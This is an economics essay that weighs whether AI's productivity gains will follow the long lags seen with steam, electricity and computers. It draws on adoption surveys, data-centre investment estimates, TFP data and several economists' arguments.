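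Eichengreen's framework does not easily explain such a long wait, since he thinks early steam engines required little adaptation. Crafts argues that the engines were not good enough. Engineers took decades to learn how to build safe high-pressure boilers, and steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. A Watt engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century did with five. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in 1830, £13 in 1850 and £8 in 1870. Waiting for costs to fall also helped delay electricity. Anyone using Eichengreen's two questions should therefore also ask how much better or cheaper the technology must become before most firms want it.

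### Computers

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, reports that American TFP growth, adjusted for changes in the quality of workers and equipment, fell from about 1.4% a year in 1929–66 to 0.04% a year in 1966–89. Official figures for 1988–96, which use a different method, show growth of 0.11% a year.

David considered three explanations: statisticians were missing the gains, enthusiasts had oversold computers, or the change to a digital economy was slow. He had favored the third since 1989 and called himself a "cautious optimist". Such a change usually takes decades because it requires new equipment, skills, laws and habits, and firms would waste some investment on methods that failed. He thought a strong revival was possible but warned that no market mechanism guaranteed it.

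The revival was already under way, though by Gordon's figures it faded after 2004. So David was right to expect faster growth, but nothing in the comparison with electricity suggested that it would end so soon. He and Wright describe the surge of the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s.

Crafts thinks economists had expected too much of computers. Even before 1995, computers were adding more to growth each year than steam ever had. Eichengreen's view that computers resemble steam in their limited effect is therefore hard to reconcile with Crafts's figures, although Eichengreen cites a later version of the 2001 paper as his authority on steam. Part of the gap between computers and steam arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts estimates that this adjustment adds roughly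 0.2 points to the computer figures. Without it, the contribution of computers before 1995 would still be far larger than that of steam and about equal to that of electricity in 1899–1929.

The two accounts can be reconciled. Most of the growth Crafts attributes to computers comes from the amount of equipment firms bought and from rapid progress in making it. He leaves out gains from better ways of working in the firms that used the equipment, because economists had not managed to measure them. For electricity in the 1920s, such reorganisation supplied about 0.7 of the 0.98 points. Eichengreen may therefore be right that few sectors had learned to use computers well, even though spending on computers was adding a good deal to growth.

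### What a few successes can show

These histories show that productivity figures can disappoint for decades before a large gain. They also suggest what to look for in the meantime, such as a falling price, new buildings or working methods, and old equipment that owners are ready to replace. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a new technology is to succeed, because historians chose them knowing how they turned out.

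Looking only at steam, electricity and computers leaves out technologies that fell short of their promise. Nuclear power is one example, and researchers don't now study it to learn how long a productivity boom takes to arrive. David recalls that the atomic age promised electricity too cheap to meter, and that no technology between then and the computer captured the public's imagination as much.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing failures matter. Suppose that 20 technologies look promising and four of them transform the economy, all after a slow start. Of the other 16, 12 also start slowly. Slow starters then have a 25% chance of success (4 in 16), compared with 20% for all 20 technologies. Someone who studied only the four successes would see a slow start every time and might take it for a good sign, even though it barely changes the odds.

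Even the number of cases is uncertain. Some economists' lists of general-purpose technologies include the waterwheel, lasers and the factory system, and David and Wright worry that the concept is "getting out of hand". A longer list would help only if historians chose the technologies before knowing the results.

Much of the apparent shortening of the lags, from 80 or 100 years for steam to 40 for electricity and about 25 for computers, depends on when the counting starts, so it may not mean that AI's lag will be shorter still. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, date the electrical era from 1894 and the computer era from 1971, and find that productivity growth in both tended to be lower than in other periods. Counted from those dates, the electrical surge of 1919 and the computer surge of 1995 each came after about 25 years. The lag for AI will also depend on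 the starting date, which could be the research of the 1950s or the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

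## Whether the data on AI fit the pattern so far

Eichengreen's comparisons suggest checking how many activities can use AI productively, whether firms are making the investments it needs, and whether productivity has begun to rise. He has not checked these against current data himself, and he might dispute the answers given here.

### How widely AI applies

Estimates of the share of American firms that use AI vary widely. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports about 18% at the end of 2025, based on a Census Bureau survey, while the consultancy McKinsey found 88% in November of that year. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, attribute much of the gap to which firms answered. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of firms, few of them large, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly from large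 corporations, which appear to use AI far more.

Many people who use AI also use it only a little. Half of American workers told Gallup in late 2025 that they had used AI at work, but only 13% used it every day. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), which draws on a survey of executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing quickly, though most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

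Heavy use is concentrated in a few kinds of work. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI skills, against 7% across all sectors. When Anthropic sorted conversations with its Claude models by occupation, programmers and scientists had a large share of requests relative to their share of jobs. Occupations employing 87.6% of American workers had a share of requests roughly equal to their share of jobs, or lower. Those conversations come from one company's models, so they may exaggerate the concentration.

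Eichengreen counted computers as narrow because few sectors gained from them, even though nearly all bought them. AI in 2026 looks similar, since many sectors use it but few use it heavily. But ChatGPT was released only four years earlier, and electricity would also have looked narrow in 1886, four years after Edison began selling it.

Baily and colleagues therefore look beyond current use and ask whether generative AI has the traits of a general-purpose technology. They find that it has led to many further inventions, such as coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out tasks of many steps on their own). They also find that the core technology has improved steadily, with the cost of training a model of a given size halving about every eight months until 2024. They are least sure whether firms will reorganise to use it. Older kinds of AI spread mainly among firms that were digital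 from the start and had less to change, and they call it an open question whether other firms will follow.

They also think generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", a tool that makes research itself more productive, as the microscope did. If so, it could keep adding to growth by speeding up other inventions. Some of their evidence for this is weak. The number of American patents related to AI rose by half, but that rise had already happened by 2019, and the patents reflect research on AI more than research done with it. About 60 listed companies a quarter mention AI when they discuss research, which is evidence of interest but not of results.

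Carollo and colleagues offer better examples. One is OpenAI's apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Another is AlphaFold, which biologists use to predict the shapes of proteins. But discoveries differ in how soon they can affect output. A mathematician can use a proof at once, while a company that designs a drug with AlphaFold still has to test it on patients and set up production.

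### Data centres and redesigned work

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American data-centre projects will require about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. Relative to the economy, that would exceed the country's booms in canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecommunications. Capital investment by five large technology companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. It is projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the cash their operations bring in for the first time.

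The $10.3 trillion depends on developers finishing what they have planned. Much of the equipment will also wear out or become obsolete sooner than the comparison with electrification suggests. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical AI campus is computing hardware, which goes out of date much faster than a dam or a railway line.

Like a power station, a data centre supplies a service but doesn't change how its customers work. The counterpart of the redesigned factory is a firm that has rearranged its jobs, software and approvals around AI, and Van Nieuwerburgh's total includes no spending of that kind. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that nobody can directly observe what firms spend on fitting AI into their own systems. Record investment in data centres is thus good evidence that suppliers expect demand, but it provides very little evidence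 about whether users have adapted.

The missing adaptation is visible in software development. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. To release a program, a team also has to decide what to build, then test, review and approve it, so a faster coder soon ends up waiting for those steps.

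A standard formula gives a sense of the constraint. If a share *s* of the work becomes *k* times as fast and the rest stays the same, then:

Output gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) − 1

A rise of 180% makes *k* equal to 2.8. The study did not measure coding's share of the work, but if it were 36%, a figure chosen here to fit the result, releases would rise by 30%. At that share, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only 56%. To gain more, a company would have to speed up or drop the other steps, much as factory owners had to take down the shafts and belts. Downloads did not keep pace with releases, so some of the extra software may be worth little.

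### Whether productivity has risen

Labour productivity has grown faster since the pandemic. In his Economic Innovation Group paper of August 2026, Syverson puts its growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and 2.2% since mid-2022. If the faster rate lasted ten years, GDP per head would be 7% higher than at the slower rate. In the latest quarter, the third of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026).

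One quarter is a poor guide, however. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports growth of 2.1% over the year to that quarter. It had reported 2.2% for the year to the second quarter in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The new quarter was strong, but so was the 2025 quarter it replaced, so the annual figure did not improve. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton says the main change in GDP growth from the previous quarter came from inventories, the goods that firms had produced but not yet sold. Firms can't add to their stocks at that pace for long.

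Labour productivity can also rise without better technology, if firms buy more equipment or work their people and machines harder. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, a data series that the bank updated in August 2026, tries to remove both effects. For the year to the second quarter of 2026, its figures imply this breakdown for American business:

| Source of labour productivity growth | Percentage points |
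|---|---|
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| More intensive use of people and machines | 1.5 |
| Everything else, including technology | −0.4 |
| Total | 2.0 |

The −0.4 figure is growth in total factor productivity (TFP) after adjusting for intensity of use, so this measure shows no sign of a gain from AI. The estimate varies widely, though, from an annual rate of 2.35% in the third quarter of 2025 to −2.19% in the second quarter of 2026. In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, the bank's researchers take a longer view by comparing recent figures with 2022. They also find that labour productivity has risen without a broader gain in TFP, and infer that workers have better tools. In Eichengreen's terms, firms seem to have bought the new equipment but not yet gained much from reorganisation.

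Economists disagree about how much AI contributed to the faster growth in labour productivity. Carollo and colleagues think its effect has been small so far, since most of the pickup came before generative AI had spread. Syverson agrees that AI was probably not the sole initial cause, but thinks it may be contributing now. He compared sectors and found that those with more AI adoption tended to contribute more to the acceleration, though the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The link becomes more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity growth sped up despite little use of AI, but Syverson warns that leaving out a sector that doesn't fit the pattern puts the analysis on "thin statistical ice".

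Philip Luck is more sceptical in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS. He finds that output has grown about as fast as it did in 2013–2019, while hours worked have grown much more slowly. He attributes this to firms keeping more staff than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and later letting the number shrink. Industries that had held on to the most workers cut back most. None of his six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries cut hours or became more productive.

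Luck's industry data end in 2024, so they cannot rule out an effect since then. His explanation can also apply only for a limited time, because firms can shed a surplus of workers only once. If labour productivity is still growing at more than 2% a year in 2028, hiring in 2021 will be an unconvincing explanation for it.

The dispute already matters for budgets. According to Luck, the Congressional Budget Office first included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline forecast in February 2026. In 2021, Eichengreen had advised budget offices not to count on extra output before it exists. Luck estimates that the government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years if the part of the acceleration in productivity due to slower growth in hours worked fully reversed.

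Brynjolfsson, the best-known optimist, thinks the United States is moving from investing in AI to harvesting the gains. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also saw signs of AI in the aggregate figures in March 2026, after a large upward revision. The figures since then have not strengthened their case. Annual growth in labour productivity fell from roughly 2.5% in the first quarter to 2.1% in the third, and adjusted TFP growth fell from about zero to slightly negative.

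In Brynjolfsson's own J-curve model, official figures should overstate productivity gains during the harvest phase, so weak adjusted TFP is harder to explain there. It fits more easily with the investment phase, or with a technology that has not yet had much effect.

### The case for a shorter lag

AI has some advantages over electricity. Most firms can use it on computers and networks they already own, and its price began falling early. Electric power became much cheaper only about three decades after Edison's first sales. According to Baily and colleagues, a given amount of computing on a graphics chip cost about 98% less in 2024 than in 2007. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. But some of AI's costs are rising, because the rush to build data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips.

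The more unusual advantage is that AI may do part of the adapting. An AI system can write the software that connects two old databases or draft a new procedure for handling claims, whereas an electric motor could not draw up plans for a better factory. How soon AI can do such work well depends on how fast it improves. Steam engines took most of a century to cut their coal use by 60%, but recent progress in AI has been very fast. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model.

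A freelance project is easier to hand over to AI than a reorganisation, because it comes with written instructions and a clear end. Someone redesigning a hospital's admissions needs to know things that no one has written down and have the authority to change other people's jobs. AI could shorten the planning and building of a new system, but people could still spend months arguing over who does what.

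If the optimists are right, AI's lag may be closer to the assembly line's ten years than to electricity's forty. Adjusted TFP would then rise clearly by about 2032, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Brynjolfsson's view implies that gains would appear sooner, in the figures for the next two or three years.

Slow overall growth in 2032 would not by itself refute the optimists, since Syverson warns that unrecorded investment can hide gains for more than a decade. The evidence against them would be stronger if AI were cheap and most workers used it daily, yet the firms that adopted it first were no more productive than their rivals. It would also count against them if AI agents could do most freelance projects and companies still took as long as ever to reorganise.

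### The case for slow or small gains

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey emphasises the time it takes to check AI's output. Suppose a professional needs ten hours to do a project and two hours to check an AI's version, and must start from scratch if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds 2.5% of the time, the average project takes 11.75 hours (2 + 0.975 × 10), longer than it would without AI. At a success rate of 41.3% it takes about 7.9 hours, and at 90% it takes three.

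This arithmetic helps explain how AI could improve enormously without much effect on productivity so far. But it also implies that the gains could arrive quickly once systems are reliable enough, so it is a weaker argument for a long delay. The exception is work that takes nearly as long to check as to do. If checking takes eight hours, the AI has to succeed more than 80% of the time to save any time. Some legal and medical work may be like this, especially where a person remains liable for mistakes.

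Institutions could delay the gains for longer. In case studies of the information, healthcare, finance and electricity industries, Baily and colleagues found barriers such as regulation, skill shortages and high adoption costs, and some attempts to use generative AI had disappointed. Brown (2026) reports in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* that technology executives described major productivity gains at a Federal Reserve conference that November, while the investor Marc Andreessen warned that regulation could limit AI's impact. The executives' accounts may be a little optimistic, since Baslandze and colleagues found that measured gains lag behind the gains executives perceive.

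AI could also produce real gains without raising the growth rate. Baily and colleagues note that computers and older forms of AI have supported productivity growth for years, and that their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would then have to replace that contribution before growth could speed up. If it did no more than that, growth would stay at its old rate, and many people would wrongly conclude that AI had achieved nothing.

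If institutions determine how quickly the gains arrive, a lag of about 25 years, like the computer's, would put the surge in the late 2040s, and a lag of 40 years, like electricity's, would put it in the early 2060s. If the gains are just small, there will be no surge. Either view would be hard to defend if adjusted TFP grew for several years at around 2%, the rate Eichengreen gives for 1996–2004, and if productivity in the industries that use AI most pulled away from the rest. Output growth should then pick up too. Luck notes that output grew by about 5% a year in 1995–2000, compared with about 2.4% in the year to mid-2026, according to the San Francisco Fed. In July 2026, Soto and colleagues reported that productivity had grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in others, but that the trends had been fairly consistent over time.
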